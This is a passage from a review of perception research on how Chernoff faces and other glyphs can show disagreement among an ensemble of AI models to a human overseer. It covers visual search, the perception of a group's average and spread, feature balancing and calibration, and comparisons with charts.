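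The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Overseers seldom get such immediate feedback, and its absence may partly protect them. Caruso and colleagues also describe a remedy from earlier experiments, in which short blocks with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report targets in the ordinary blocks that followed. An audit could try the same with cases on which the models are known to disagree.

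### Letting the program point

The overseer may not need to search unaided, because the program already has every member's output and can calculate which one lies furthest from the rest and mark that face. Colour would be an obvious choice for the mark, since Nelson and colleagues describe it as the most effective dimension for finding a single feature. They also warn that colour can give one variable an unwanted advantage over the others, which would be a fault in an ordinary feature but is useful in a mark meant to stand out.

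Sivagnanasundaram (2017), in *Non-linear redundant mapping of contrast in multivariate glyph displays*, tested a similar idea for people who supervise many automated systems at once. The display used extra contrast to emphasise values of a glyph's feature within a chosen range. This helped people find the glyph with the highest or lowest value of a variable, but the benefit could shrink when many glyphs fell in the range at once. Extra contrast would therefore be better suited to showing one model that differs from 49 others than a 26 to 24 split, where it would highlight nearly half the faces.

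## Judging how varied a group of faces is

An overseer who only wants to know how much the models disagree can skip this search and judge at a glance whether the whole group of faces looks mixed.

### Summary perception

People can often describe a group of things better than they can any one item in it. Someone who glances at a tree can judge the typical size of its leaves without remembering any single leaf. Psychologists call this quick visual estimate of a group's average or spread "summary perception" or "ensemble perception". The second term is unrelated to ensembles of AI models. Whitney, Haberman and Sweeny (2014) suggest that summary perception gives people a rough impression of everything in view, even though they can't access many of the details.

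In 2007 and 2009, Haberman and Whitney reported that people can judge the average expression of a set of faces, and do so as well with 16 faces as with 4. *Capacity and architecture of emotional face-ensemble coding* cites several studies in which people were faster when the display had more faces.

Ji and Pourtois, in *Capacity limitations to extract the mean emotion from multiple facial expressions*, doubt that the number of faces matters so little. The 2007 and 2009 sets contained only four different expressions of one person, so a set of 16 showed each expression four times, and participants might have done about as well by looking at only one or two faces. Ji and Pourtois showed 4, 8 or 16 faces of different people for half a second, in three experiments with 24 participants each. When the expressions varied widely, participants judged the average less accurately as the number of faces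 rose, at least when the researchers scored the answers against each participant's own ratings of the faces. When the expressions were similar, the number made no difference. A large ensemble of models may therefore be hardest to summarise when the models disagree most.

The overseer has to see the spread to detect disagreement. Even a perfect estimate of the average isn't enough, because divided models can have the same average as undecided ones.

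### Sensitivity to spread

Haberman, Lee and Whitney (2015), in *Mixed emotions*, tested how people judge the variety of expressions in a group of faces. They used 150 pictures blended from photographs of one person. The pictures formed a loop from happy to sad to angry and back to happy, with 50 steps between one emotion and the next. Three observers saw a group of 4 or 16 faces for one second. They then saw a second group with an unrelated average expression, and turned a mouse wheel until its faces looked as varied as those in the first. The variance of the first group ranged from 0, for identical faces, to 320 squared steps.

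Observers matched low variances fairly well but seemed to be guessing when the variance was 180 or more. At 180, each of the four expressions was 12 steps from the next, so the group covered 36 steps, or 72% of the distance from happy to sad. Guessing at high variances is a problem for an overseer, who most needs to tell a serious disagreement from a very serious one. Group size had no effect, but the groups of 16 again contained only four different expressions.

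In another experiment, four observers saw the faces upside down. They matched the variance less precisely than when the faces were upright, so they can't have relied only on simple cues such as brightness.

In a third experiment, three observers saw two groups of faces, one after the other, and picked the more varied one. They were right 75% of the time when one group was uniform and the other had a variance of about 46, which corresponds to expressions six steps apart. When the less varied group had a variance of 20, the other group's variance had to be about 60 higher for observers to reach the same accuracy.

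The researchers ran this last experiment to check that people see degrees of spread and don't just sort groups into uniform and mixed, but it only partly shows this. The less varied group never had a variance above 20, so nobody had to compare a variance of 180 with one of 320. An observer who could only tell clearly mixed groups from nearly uniform ones might have done well. The results therefore support using faces to flag a divided ensemble more than using them to rank divided ensembles by severity.

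Three or four observers are also too few to show how much people differ in this ability, although each completed hundreds of trials. Phillips, Slepian and Hughes (2018) provide broader support. They found in nine studies that people quickly and accurately perceive how much a group varies in race, gender and dominance.

### Outliers that count for less

The groups in the variance experiments had evenly spaced expressions, but in an ensemble, all the models but one may agree. *The Outlier Paradox*, by Epstein, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, describes a similar case that Haberman and Whitney studied in 2010. Participants saw 12 faces, two of which were 60 units from the average of the rest on a 150-unit scale, and then adjusted a face to show the group's average. Their answers indicated that they had largely filtered out the two odd faces. They seem not to have done this deliberately, because participants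 who were asked to find the most deviant face did no better than chance.

Epstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with tilted lines. Their 26 participants saw 12 lines for 0.2 seconds. Ten lines had similar tilts, and the other two were about 72° away from them, which shifted the average of all 12 by about 12° (2 × 72 / 12). Participants partly discounted the two outliers. Their answers fitted the average of the ten similar lines better than the average of all 12, but were still shifted towards the outliers.

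The researchers covered the lines after 50 to 500 milliseconds. The outliers had less influence at longer viewing times, and at 500 milliseconds their influence was no longer detectable. Epstein and colleagues propose that the visual system forms a rough average, gives less weight to items far from it, and repeats the process. A slightly longer glance could therefore make a single dissenting face harder to notice, at least until the overseer inspects the faces one by one.

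These experiments measured how people judge the average of a group of faces, but an overseer needs to judge the spread. If people also filter out unusual faces before judging spread, an ensemble with one dissenter will look nearly unanimous. They may instead judge spread before filtering, or notice the odd face because they are looking for disagreement. None of these studies shows which happens.

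### Groups that look more emotional than they are

Strong expressions can also count for too much when people judge a group's average expression. In *The Crowd Emotion Amplification Effect*, Goldenberg, Weisz and colleagues (2021) showed people up to 12 pictures of one man for about a second. His expressions ranged from 1 (neutral) to 50 (very angry or very happy). Participants then adjusted a neutral face until it showed the group's average.

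| Study (50 people each) | What was new | Average overestimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 12 faces for 1 second | 2.87 |
| Second | Viewing times of 1, 1.4 or 1.8 seconds | 2.39 |
| Third | Always 12 faces, with eye tracking | 0.73 |

In the first two studies, the overestimate grew with the number of faces. It was also larger when people saw the faces for 1.8 seconds than when they saw them for 1 second.

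Participants' eye movements may explain this. They looked at only about three of the 12 faces. They were no more likely to look at an emotional face than at a neutral one, but they looked at emotional faces for longer. Their answers correlated at 0.45 with the average of the faces they looked at, weighted by viewing time, and at 0.26 with the true average of all 12.

Later work finds the effect more reliably for negative expressions. In *Angry Crowd Bias in the News*, 265 people rated news pictures after seeing each for a second. They overestimated the anger of crowds more than that of individuals, but there was no such effect for happy crowds. *Depressive Tendency Biases Ensemble Perception of Emotional Faces* also reports the effect for negative expressions. When people viewed the faces for two seconds, it was larger in those with a strong depressive tendency, so two overseers might get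 different impressions from the same screen. The effect may also occur when someone pages through faces, since *Amplification in the evaluation of multiple emotional expressions over time* (Goldenberg, Schöne and colleagues, 2022) reports it for expressions seen one after another.

Overestimating the average doesn't by itself make a group look more divided. It matters more on a screen with one face per case, where a frown marks a split among the models, because a few deep frowns could make the models seem to disagree more than they do. An overseer who estimates how many cases are split may make a different error. *Stay calm in crowds* (Luo, Bartlett and Nicholls, 2025) reports four online experiments in which 584 people judged whether two kinds of expression were equally common in a crowd. Participants underestimated the number of emotional faces.

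### Two ensembles with the same variance

Suppose mouth curvature shows the probability that an X-ray is abnormal, with a full frown at 0, a straight mouth at 0.5 and a full smile at 1. In one ensemble, nine members give 0.5 and one gives 1. In another, ten members give evenly spaced values from 0.315 to 0.785. Both ensembles have a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.0225, so a program that measures disagreement by variance would give them the same score.

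Comparing them with the experiments requires a conversion. If the range from frown to smile corresponds to the 50 steps between the sad and happy photographs, which is only a guess, the variance is 0.0225 × 50² = 56 squared steps. Observers could tell a mixed group from a uniform one 75% of the time at a variance of 46, so a viewer should usually see that the evenly spread ensemble is more mixed than a unanimous one. This prediction is fairly direct because the experiment also used evenly spread groups.

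For the ensemble with one dissenter, the prediction depends on how much the viewer discounts the odd face. If it gets a weight v and every other face a weight of 1, then

apparent mean = (9 × 0.5 + v) / (9 + v)

apparent variance = 0.25 × 9v / (9 + v)²

| Ensemble | Weight of the dissenter | Apparent mean | Apparent standard deviation | Apparent variance in squared steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | – | 0.55 | 0.15 | 56 |
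| One dissenter | 1 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 56 |
| One dissenter | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 31 |
| One dissenter | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 16 |
| One dissenter | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

At half weight, the dissenter no longer lifts the group above the threshold of 46, and the overseer could easily mistake the ensemble for a unanimous one. These weights are invented. The discounting experiments used two outliers among 12 items, and the odd faces were 60 units from the rest. This dissenter is only 25 steps away, and viewers might discount a milder outlier less.

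The two biases would shift the apparent average of this ensemble in opposite directions. Ignoring the dissenter would lower it from 0.55 to 0.50. An overestimate of 2.87 points, the largest that Goldenberg and colleagues found, would raise it by about 0.03, to 0.58. They say it is unclear whether strong outliers increase or reduce the overestimate, so the experiments don't show whether the apparent average would be closer to 0.50 or 0.58.

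The evenly spread ensemble, with four frowning faces and six smiling ones, has no outlier to discount. Goldenberg and colleagues never mixed happy and angry faces in one group, partly because extra attention to both extremes could cancel out, so their results don't predict which way the estimated average would shift. The estimate would probably be less precise, however. Epstein and colleagues compared lines that included two outliers with lines evenly spread over the same range, and their 16 participants judged the average tilt less accurately for the evenly spread lines. That comparison is close to this example because the variances were similar, at roughly 770 and 680 squared degrees by calculation.

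A lone dissenter is also easier to miss than evenly spread disagreement when viewers look at only a few faces. *Understanding Mood of the Crowd with Facial Expressions* cites an estimate that people base a summary on about the square root of the number of items, or about three faces out of ten. Three faces chosen at random include the lone dissenter 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, the viewer looks directly at three straight mouths. Any three faces from the evenly spread ensemble differ from one another, so the viewer always sees some sign of disagreement. With 49 members in agreement and one dissenter, a sample of seven would include the dissenter only 14% of the time. These figures probably exaggerate the risk, because viewers do pick up something from faces at the edge of their vision.

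A viewer may make a different mistake when an ensemble splits into two camps. In *Ensemble Coding of Crowd with Cross-Category Facial Expressions*, people who saw faces from two emotion categories later tended to recognise the average of those faces as one of the group, choosing it as often as the faces they had seen, although it had never appeared. An overseer might likewise remember an undecided model when the real ones leaned in opposite directions. That experiment used fairly similar expressions, though, and viewers may not blend a deep frown with a broad smile.

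### From one expression to several features

All these experiments used photographs or blends of photographs, so the findings may not carry over to Chernoff faces. The faces in the variance experiments also belonged to one person, whereas AI-Spectra's robots look more like a crowd of different people, because 12 of their features show how each network was trained. *The effects of race, gender, and alcohol cues on anger perception* cites a study that found the same bias towards anger whether a crowd showed one person's face or several people's, but the study's crowds had at most four faces.

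A bigger gap is that the faces in the variance experiments varied along one path of expressions. When a blended photograph becomes happier, its mouth, eyes and cheeks change together, so one number can describe each face, and the variance of that number can describe the group. The features of a Chernoff face, however, can vary independently. Ten models might agree on the variable shown by the mouth, differ slightly on the one shown by the eyes and differ greatly on the one shown by the eyebrows. The formula for perceived spread used earlier assumes that viewers combine these differences into one total. Viewers might instead judge the group by the mouths alone, and these experiments support neither possibility.

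A designer could come closer to the conditions Haberman and colleagues tested by letting one variable control the whole expression, so that the mouth, eyes and eyebrows move together. The overseer would then see the same disagreement in each of these features, but the face could no longer show several variables at once.

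## Correcting for unequal weights

A designer who knows which features viewers notice most can correct for the difference by changing which variable goes on which feature, or by redrawing the features so that equal differences in the data look more nearly equal.

### Giving important variables the heavy features

The easiest correction is to keep the unequal weights, rank the variables by importance and the features by perceptual weight, and pair them in order. Nelson recommends this for maps, and De Soete and De Corte credit a version of the idea to a 1981 marketing paper by Huff, Mahajan and Black.

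Unequal weights can suit an overseer. If missing a tumour is four times as bad as missing a fracture, the designer can put the tumour variable on a feature with a weight of 1 and the fracture variable on one with a weight of 0.25. Disagreement about the tumour then looks four times as large as equal disagreement about the fracture. But the features' weights seldom have the same ratios as the designer's priorities. If the fracture matters 80% as much as the tumour, a weight of 0.25 understates its importance by a factor of 3.2. Priorities can also change from case to case, while the mapping has to stay the same because viewers must remember which variable the mouth shows.

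Dropping the five features that had no clear effect at Ghent reduces the inequality and leaves 10 of the 15 tested features, which is enough for many ensembles. The remaining features still differ in weight, though, and the Ghent method may have missed some features that people do notice.

Kabulov proposed holding some features constant and dividing each variable into three or four classes, such as "good" and "satisfactory". A mouth would then have at most four clearly different curves. Nelson identifies the drawback as lost detail, which is a serious problem when the faces are meant to show disagreement. With class boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, two models at 0.24 and 0.26 get different mouths, while two models at 0.26 and 0.49 get the same one.

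### Searching for a faithful mapping

In 1983, Robert Jacob suggested searching for combinations of features that make faces look as similar as their data are. As De Soete and De Corte describe it, the perceived similarities between faces should correspond closely to the Euclidean (straight-line) distances between the rows of data.

They call this goal "somewhat arbitrary" and hard to achieve. They don't explain why they consider it arbitrary, but one reason could be that Euclidean distance gives a full-range difference the same weight on every variable, while an overseer may consider some variables more important than others.

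Twenty faces form 190 pairs. At the Ghent students' pace of about 17 seconds per pair, one viewer would need 54 minutes to rate them all, and that would test only one of the five billion possible mappings for eight variables. A program could instead predict the similarities from estimated weights and search the mappings without asking viewers, but the accuracy of those weights would limit the accuracy of the result.

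Even a perfect search can only pick features whose weights are already similar; it can't make the weights equal. Suppose five features have weights of 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, and the designer needs three. The largest weight is twice the smallest among the three strongest features, but only 1.25 times the smallest among the three weakest, so the weakest three reproduce distances more faithfully. A search for faithful distances may therefore leave out the mouth and choose features that show every disagreement faintly but in proportion.

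Jacob also tested mappings chosen for their meaning. According to Nelson, he represented personality traits with suitable facial features, such as depression with the curvature of the mouth. People without training could then consistently match each face to a written description of the same personality. They lost this advantage when he assigned the traits arbitrarily. Choosing features for their meaning may conflict with showing distances faithfully, since the feature with the right meaning may have the wrong weight.

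### How balancing works

Rescaling is more direct because it changes the weights themselves. In the distance model, a feature's weight is proportional to the range over which the program draws it. If mouth curvature has a weight of 1 and eyebrow height a weight of 0.25, the designer can shrink the mouth's range from [−4, 4] to [−1, 1] so that both have a weight of 0.25.

In the example with two X-rays, the perceived spread is then 0.075 for the split over the tumour and 0.025 for the split over the fracture, so the tumour case correctly looks three times as divided as the fracture case. But the fracture split looks a quarter as large as it did before, so an overseer could miss it. Stretching the eyebrows' range fourfold would avoid this, if the face had room for it.

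In *Emoji and Chernoff*, Colasanti, Borgo and Jones (2019) turned rescaling into a procedure they call balancing. They applied it to their own glyph, the Emoji, a round yellow face that shows five variables through the depth of the smile, the size of each eye and the width of each eyebrow.

Ten visualisation experts first saw pairs of Emoji that differed on one feature, and chose the one with the higher overall value as quickly as they could. They were right almost every time, so accuracy couldn't separate the features, but response times could. People responded fastest to the smile. The balancing rule turns these times into weights for the drawing program:

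weight = 1 + log(mean response time for this feature / mean response time for the others)

The program multiplies the feature's size by this weight. If people take 6 seconds when an eyebrow differs and an average of 5 seconds when another feature does, the eyebrow's weight is

1 + ln(6 / 5) = 1 + 0.18 = 1.18

and the program draws it 18% larger. A feature that took 4 seconds against 5 for the others would get a weight of 0.78 and shrink by 22%. The researchers then measure again and correct the feature with the largest remaining gap. They repeat this until the response times no longer differ significantly.

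These figures use the natural logarithm, but the paper doesn't state the base. With base 10, the eyebrow would grow by 8%, and with base 2 by 26%. Repeating the measurement can make up for a step that is too small, so the base may matter little for modest gaps. Large gaps can be a problem, because with the natural logarithm, a feature that took less than about 37% of the others' time would get a negative size.

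The stopping rule can end the procedure while the features are still unequal, because with ten people even a fairly large difference in response time may not be statistically significant. With a larger group, the procedure would detect smaller differences and continue for longer.

Balancing also requires features that can grow and shrink smoothly. AI-Spectra's robots have one, two or three eyes, so the number of eyes cannot be scaled by a factor of 1.18.

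### Three glyphs and four tasks

The main study by Colasanti and colleagues had 18 participants, nearly all from computer science. They compared the Emoji with a Chernoff face and a star glyph. A star glyph has one arm per variable, and each arm's length shows the variable's value. In this version, lines joined the ends of neighbouring arms.

The Chernoff face also showed five variables, using mouth curvature, eye width, eyebrow length, nose length, and the slant of the eyes and eyebrows. The other 13 features stayed at their midpoints.

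One task was to choose which of two glyphs had the higher overall value, when four of their five variables were identical. This resembles two models that disagree on only one variable. Participants also looked for a target glyph in a grid of 25 or 36, and for a given row of three glyphs in a grid of 36. The last task repeated the first one with the balanced Emoji in place of the original. These are the average shares of correct answers before balancing:

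| Task | Chernoff face | Emoji | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the higher of two glyphs | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Find one glyph in a grid | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Find a row of three glyphs | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

When choosing between two glyphs, participants were significantly more accurate with the Emoji and the star than with the Chernoff face, and they were faster with the star than with either face. They were also fastest with the star when looking for a single glyph.

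Participants searching for a row of three were significantly more accurate with Chernoff faces than with stars (p = 0.008, where p is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two were equally accurate). No glyph was significantly faster than another. When participants picked the wrong row of Emoji, it tended to resemble the right one, while their wrong choices among stars looked more random.

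In Colasanti and colleagues' study, participants found a single Chernoff face and a row of three equally often, and they found a row of Emoji less often than a single Emoji. These accuracy figures don't support the researchers' suggestion that a group of faces is easier to find in a crowd than a single face. Thirteen of the 18 participants also rated the search for a row as hard. The faces did better only in comparison with the stars.

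Grid size had no significant effect on accuracy or speed, but this doesn't show that a target stands out at once. At the single-feature slope from the San Diego crime maps, going from 25 to 36 faces would add only about half a second, which a study with 18 people could easily miss.

### Whether balancing helped

Colasanti and colleagues write that balancing produced a "significant increase in accuracy", faster responses and more even results across the features. Their comparison of the first task with its repeat contradicts the accuracy claim.

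| Glyph | Balanced for the repeat? | Accuracy, first time | Accuracy, repeat | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernoff face | No | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Emoji | Yes | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.7 |
| Star | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The Emoji gained 2 points, which is far from significant. The Chernoff face gained 5 points without any balancing. The two unchanged glyphs gained 2.5 points on average, so practice alone could account for the Emoji's improvement.

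The results for speed are more favourable. Participants responded significantly faster to all three glyphs on the repeat, and their speed improved most with the Emoji. They were significantly faster with the Emoji than with the Chernoff face on the repeat (p = 0.001), but not the first time (p = 0.248).

However, all participants did the tasks in the same order, so the balanced Emoji always came last. The researchers argue that practice should have favoured the Chernoff face and the star, because participants had already seen those exact designs. This argument is not convincing, because participants had used the original Emoji in three tasks and the balanced version differs from it only in the size of some features. A second group that repeated the task with the original Emoji would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

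The claim that the features became more equal has a similar problem. In the first task, participants responded significantly faster to the Emoji's smile than to its left eyebrow, and this difference disappeared in the repeat. But the number of significant differences between features also fell for the Chernoff face, from four to one, without any balancing.

The Emoji also had little inequality in accuracy to correct. Its five features ranged from 0.89 to 0.93 before balancing and from 0.91 to 0.94 afterwards. The Chernoff face's features ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, so it would have been a much better test of the method.

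The paper also contradicts itself about that face. Its text describes eye width as significantly more accurate than eyebrow width and nose length, but its chart gives eye width the lowest score of the five features (0.69) and the other two the highest (0.91 and 0.88). "More" is probably a slip for "less", because a significant difference is most likely between the lowest-scoring feature and the two highest.

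If the chart is right, the mouth was the second least accurate feature, at 0.71. Yet mouth curvature and eye length were among the strongest features in the Ghent study. The tasks differ, since a viewer can see that two faces look different without knowing which one shows the higher value. A designer would then need one set of weights for noticing disagreement and another for reading its direction.

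### Equal speed is not equal appearance

Response time is an indirect measure of how different two faces look, because it includes the time people need to find the feature, compare it and decide which face has the higher value.

Suppose a change in the mouth and a change in the eyebrows look equally large, but viewers check the mouth first, so they respond in 5 seconds when the mouth differs and in 6 when the eyebrows do. The balancing rule would enlarge the eyebrow change by 18%, making it look larger than the mouth change. An overseer judging the spread of a whole group would then see too much disagreement on whatever the eyebrows represent.

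Conversely, two features can produce equal response times even though one change looks much larger than the other, because doubling an already obvious difference may hardly speed up the response. This is a particular risk with the pilot data, in which the experts were almost always right.

### Measuring the smallest visible difference

A calibration could instead measure the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change people can detect at a chosen success rate. Colasanti and colleagues used JNDs from research on shapes and curves to keep targets and distractors distinguishable, but not to set the features' weights.

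*The Malleable Glyph (Challenge)* (Herout, Bartl and colleagues, 2025) describes how to measure the just-noticeable difference (JND) for a glyph that shows one number from 0 to 100. A viewer sees two versions of the glyph side by side and says whether the left is greater, the right is greater, or the two are equal. A third of the pairs are identical.

The differing pairs start 20 points apart. After each correct answer about such a pair, the program multiplies the gap by 0.7, so successive correct answers reduce it to 14, 9.8, 6.9 and 4.8. After a mistake, the gap goes back three steps, for example from 4.8 to 14.

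The JND is the gap at which viewers answer correctly two-thirds of the time. This corresponds to seeing the difference half the time and guessing among three answers otherwise:

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3

One observer gave 708 answers about four glyphs in roughly 20 minutes, or about 5 minutes per glyph. If each feature of a Chernoff face took as long, five features would take 25 minutes and 15 would take 75.

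The designer could then give each feature a range that contains the same number of just-noticeable differences (JNDs). Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, mouth curvature has a JND of 4 points and eyebrow height has a JND of 10. The mouth's full range contains 25 distinguishable steps, and the eyebrows' contains 10. Reducing the mouth to 40% of its range would give both features 10 steps.

Balancing the features makes the whole display as coarse as its weakest feature. With 10 steps, viewers would often fail to distinguish models that give probabilities of 0.80 and 0.85, a difference the mouth could have shown using its full range. Dropping the weakest features before balancing is therefore worthwhile, because keeping them forces the designer to weaken the others.

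### Uneven steps within one feature

Multiplying a feature's whole range by a constant also can't correct unevenness within that range. The Weber–Fechner law describes one cause. For many kinds of size, the smallest visible change is proportional to the size, so a one-millimetre change is easier to notice on a small eye than on a large one.

In Survo's drawing, eye size rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.2 as a model's value goes from 0 to 1. Two models with values of 0 and 0.2 get eye sizes of 0.10 and 0.12, a difference of 20%, while two with values of 0.8 and 1 get 0.18 and 0.20, a difference of 11%. The disagreement is the same in both pairs, but it will probably look larger between the models with small eyes.

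Herout and colleagues suggest a correction like the one that screens apply to brightness, so that the JND is the same throughout the range. For the eyes, the program could use

eye size = 0.1 × 2^value

This formula still gives 0.1 at the bottom and 0.2 at the top, but a difference of 0.2 in the value now changes the size by 15% wherever it falls. The formula assumes that the law holds exactly for cartoon eyes, which a designer would have to check. Mouth curvature needs a separate measurement because it passes through zero, where a proportional change has no meaning.

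### Comparing differences directly

Calibrating features in just-noticeable differences (JNDs) assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a difference of ten JNDs looks equally large on any two features. Viewers might detect tiny changes in both the mouth and the eyebrows but find a full smile far more striking than fully raised eyebrows.

Difference scaling tests this more directly. A viewer sees two pairs of faces and chooses the pair whose faces look more different from each other. One pair might differ only in the mouth and the other only in the eyebrows. If viewers choose each pair equally often, the two differences look equally large to them, regardless of how quickly they answer. A program can use many such choices to estimate how far apart a feature's settings look, and then redraw the settings so that each step looks equally large.

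A feature with 11 settings gives 330 ways to choose four different settings and compare the lower two with the upper two. At five seconds per comparison, judging them all would take nearly half an hour for that feature alone. Researchers can use a sample of these comparisons, but they also need comparisons between features to place all the features on a common scale.

These measurements should match the overseer's real display in the size and number of faces and in viewing time. Herout and colleagues place the glyphs next to each other and set no time limit, leaving brief viewing and greater distances to future work. A correction measured on two large faces may fail when the screen shows fifty small ones.

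### Weights that vary

Even a careful calibration gives an average over people. Colasanti and colleagues concede that the best balance may differ from user to user.

Suppose eyebrow height has an average weight of 0.25, but one overseer's weight is 0.15 and another's is 0.35. A program that stretches the range fourfold raises these to 0.6 and 1.4. The split over the tumour has a true spread of 0.3, but the first overseer would perceive 0.18 and the second 0.42. If both escalate cases above 0.25, only the second would escalate this X-ray.

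An organisation could calibrate the display for each overseer, which would take perhaps 25 minutes for five features. It might have to recalibrate as the overseer gains experience, since practice may not speed up the reading of every feature equally.

Weights also change with the task. When participants in the 2019 study chose between two Chernoff faces, they were faster with eye slant than with eye width or the mouth. When they searched a grid, they were fastest with eyebrow width. In the search, participants also responded faster to the Emoji's right eye than to its left. Colasanti and colleagues set the weights using a choice between two glyphs and tested the balanced Emoji only on the same kind of choice, so it is unknown whether balancing would help an overseer search for a dissenting model.

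The right correction also depends on the rest of the face. In the ratings of eye brightness described earlier, differences between eyes had a weight of about 0.29 above a smile and 0.09 above a neutral mouth. Multiplying eye differences by 3.4 would roughly restore full weight above a smile but leave a weight of only 0.31 above a neutral mouth. The program could correct each face according to its mouth, but then the same value would produce different eyes on different faces, and an overseer could no longer read the value from the eyes.

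A rough correction can still be worth making. In the X-ray example, doubling the eyebrows' range would put the two cases in the right order. Cases with closer spreads need much better calibration. If models have a spread of 0.22 on the eyebrows in one case and 0.20 on the mouth in another, the order is right only if the eyebrows have at least 91% of the mouth's weight.

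## How faces compare with other displays

Faces may be the wrong display even when their features are well chosen and balanced. The members' outputs are numbers, which a plain chart can show as points along a line or as bars.

### Reading positions, lengths and angles

*Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984) ranks ten ways of showing a number by how accurately people should be able to read them. Position along a common scale comes first, then position on separate but identical scales. Length, direction and angle share third place. Area is fourth, volume and curvature share fifth, and shading and colour saturation come last.

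Two experiments tested part of this ranking, each with usable answers from 51 people. In the first, people saw bar charts with two marked parts and judged what percentage the smaller was of the larger. In some charts, they could compare both parts by position on the chart's scale, while in others the parts were segments stacked at different heights, so people had to compare lengths. The second experiment compared bar charts with pie charts, which people read mainly by angle.

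Cleveland and McGill wanted to measure relative error, so they put the errors on a log scale, log₂(|judged − true| + 1/8). Because some answers were far off, they summarised people's log errors with a kind of average that outliers barely affect. Converting their averages back gives these typical errors:

| What people compared | Typical error (percentage points) | Answers more than about 16 points off |
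|---|---|---|
| Position (first experiment) | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2% |
| Length (first experiment) | 5.0 to 6.5 | 10% |
| Position (second experiment) | 1.9 | 1% |
| Angle (second experiment) | 3.9 | 9% |

The paper describes the length errors as 40% to 250% larger than the position errors. The 250% seems to be a mistake, since a factor of 2.5 means 150% larger. Angle errors were 1.96 times as large as position errors.

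The last column matters more to an overseer than the averages, because misreading a model's output by three points rarely changes a decision, but an error of 16 points can hide a disagreement or make one appear where there is none. Errors that large were 5.3 times as frequent with lengths as with positions, and 7.3 times as frequent with angles as with positions.

### Where facial features fall on this scale

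Cleveland and McGill didn't study faces, but most facial features have a rough counterpart in their ranking.

| Feature | Closest counterpart | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Eyebrow height, pupil position | Position on separate scales | 2 |
| Nose length | Length | 3 |
| Eyebrow slant | Angle | 3 |
| Size of the eyes or head | Area | 4 |
| Mouth curvature | Curvature | 5 |

No facial feature ranks first, because each face has its own scale. The order is nearly the reverse of that in the Ghent similarity ratings, where mouth curvature had the largest effect and eyebrow height had little. Both rankings can be right, since one concerns how precisely people read a value and the other how different two faces look. It is easy to see that one face smiles and another frowns, but much harder to tell whether a smile stands for 0.7 or 0.8. An overseer may therefore notice a disagreement from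 the mouths but be unable to judge its size.

The lower places in the ranking were hypotheses in 1984, based partly on earlier psychology. For many quantities, perceived size follows a power law:

perceived size = k × (actual size)^α

The exponent α is close to 1 for lengths but tends to be smaller for areas. If α were 0.8 for areas, an eye with twice the area of another would look only 1.74 times as large, and the overseer would underestimate the gap between the two models.

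A later paper by the same pair, *An experiment in graphical perception*, did test area. Of the six kinds of judgement tested, people were least accurate at judging area, behind position, length, angle and slope. The experiment did not test curvature, so its low ranking is still a guess. Accuracy also depended on the distance between the objects being compared, which matters for faces spread across a screen. All these rankings describe an average person. Davis, Pu and colleagues, who repeated and extended the 1984 experiment, point out that people may differ in which kinds of chart they read well.

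A detail in the 1984 paper suggests an easy way to improve Chernoff faces. Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95. Plain bars for these values differ in length by about 6%, which is easy to miss. If each bar sits inside a frame of height 1, the empty parts measure 0.10 and 0.05, and one is visibly twice the other. A Chernoff face usually has no similar marker for the deepest smile the program can draw. A faint outline of that smile might help, though it would add clutter.

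### Grouping by overall resemblance

Cleveland and McGill concede that a table would be better than any graph if people only wanted exact numbers, and that a graph's strength is showing patterns. But they assume that a display people read more accurately will also show patterns better. Research on faces gives some reason to doubt this.

In 1976, Jacob, Egeth and Bevan had people group data with nine related variables, shown as faces, polygons (the outlines of star glyphs, without the arms) or numbers. Nelson reports that people took longer with the faces but grouped the data more accurately. A digit is easier to read exactly than any curve or area, but nine digits don't readily form an overall impression that can be compared with that of another set.

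In MacGregor and Slovic's marathon experiment, people did best with faces, followed by bars and then star glyphs, which is the opposite of what the 1984 ranking would suggest. But they did worse when the cues were mapped to less noticeable features, so a careless mapping could have changed the result.

These two studies are among the 64 papers covered by Fuchs, Isenberg and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Experimental Studies on Data Glyphs*. Faces are the most studied type, with 25 papers, but 18 papers compared versions of a face with one another, or a face with a table or text. Only seven compared faces with circular glyphs. Faces did best in four of them and worse in three, and the results depend heavily on the opponent:

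| Task | Opponent | Faces better | Opponent better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whole glyphs | Polygon | 3 studies | None |
| Judge whole glyphs | Star glyph with arms | None | 2 studies |
| Read particular values | Polygon | None | 1 study |
| Read particular values | Star glyph with arms | 1 study | 1 study |

One study tested both tasks and appears twice. For judging whole glyphs, faces beat only the polygon, which has no arms to follow. The missing arms may not be the reason, because the studies also differ in their data and procedures. Still, the results against polygons don't show that faces beat star glyphs in general. In the Emoji study, people were faster with stars than with faces when comparing two glyphs, but more accurate with faces when looking for a row of three.

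Faces also did better than linear profiles, such as small bar charts, in three of four studies. In another experiment in the review, by Siirtola, they did worse than drawings of cars in which, for example, a bigger bonnet meant more horsepower. The data were about cars, so viewers of the drawings didn't have to learn an arbitrary code. Faces would have the same advantage for data about moods or personalities, but not for probabilities of a fracture.

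Most of the face experiments date from the 1970s and 1980s. Fuchs and colleagues write that faces now have a reputation for being inferior, although no recent study or replication confirms it, and they recommend repeating some of the old experiments. That seems fair, because the existing results are too old to rely on and mixed enough that faces shouldn't be dismissed.

### Answering questions with faces

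Faces have done worse when people answered specific questions. In 1996, Nelson and Gilmartin compared four symbols on maps of quality-of-life indicators: crosses, circles, Chernoff faces, and boxes with letters whose size showed the values. People answered questions about single values, a symbol's overall value, and trends across a region.

With enough time, people were equally accurate with every symbol. The boxed letters were the easiest to use. The faces were the hardest and consistently took the longest. Letters have an advantage because they can remind the reader which variable is which. Nelson names the small number of variables as a limitation of the study, and the advantages of faces may appear only with many variables.

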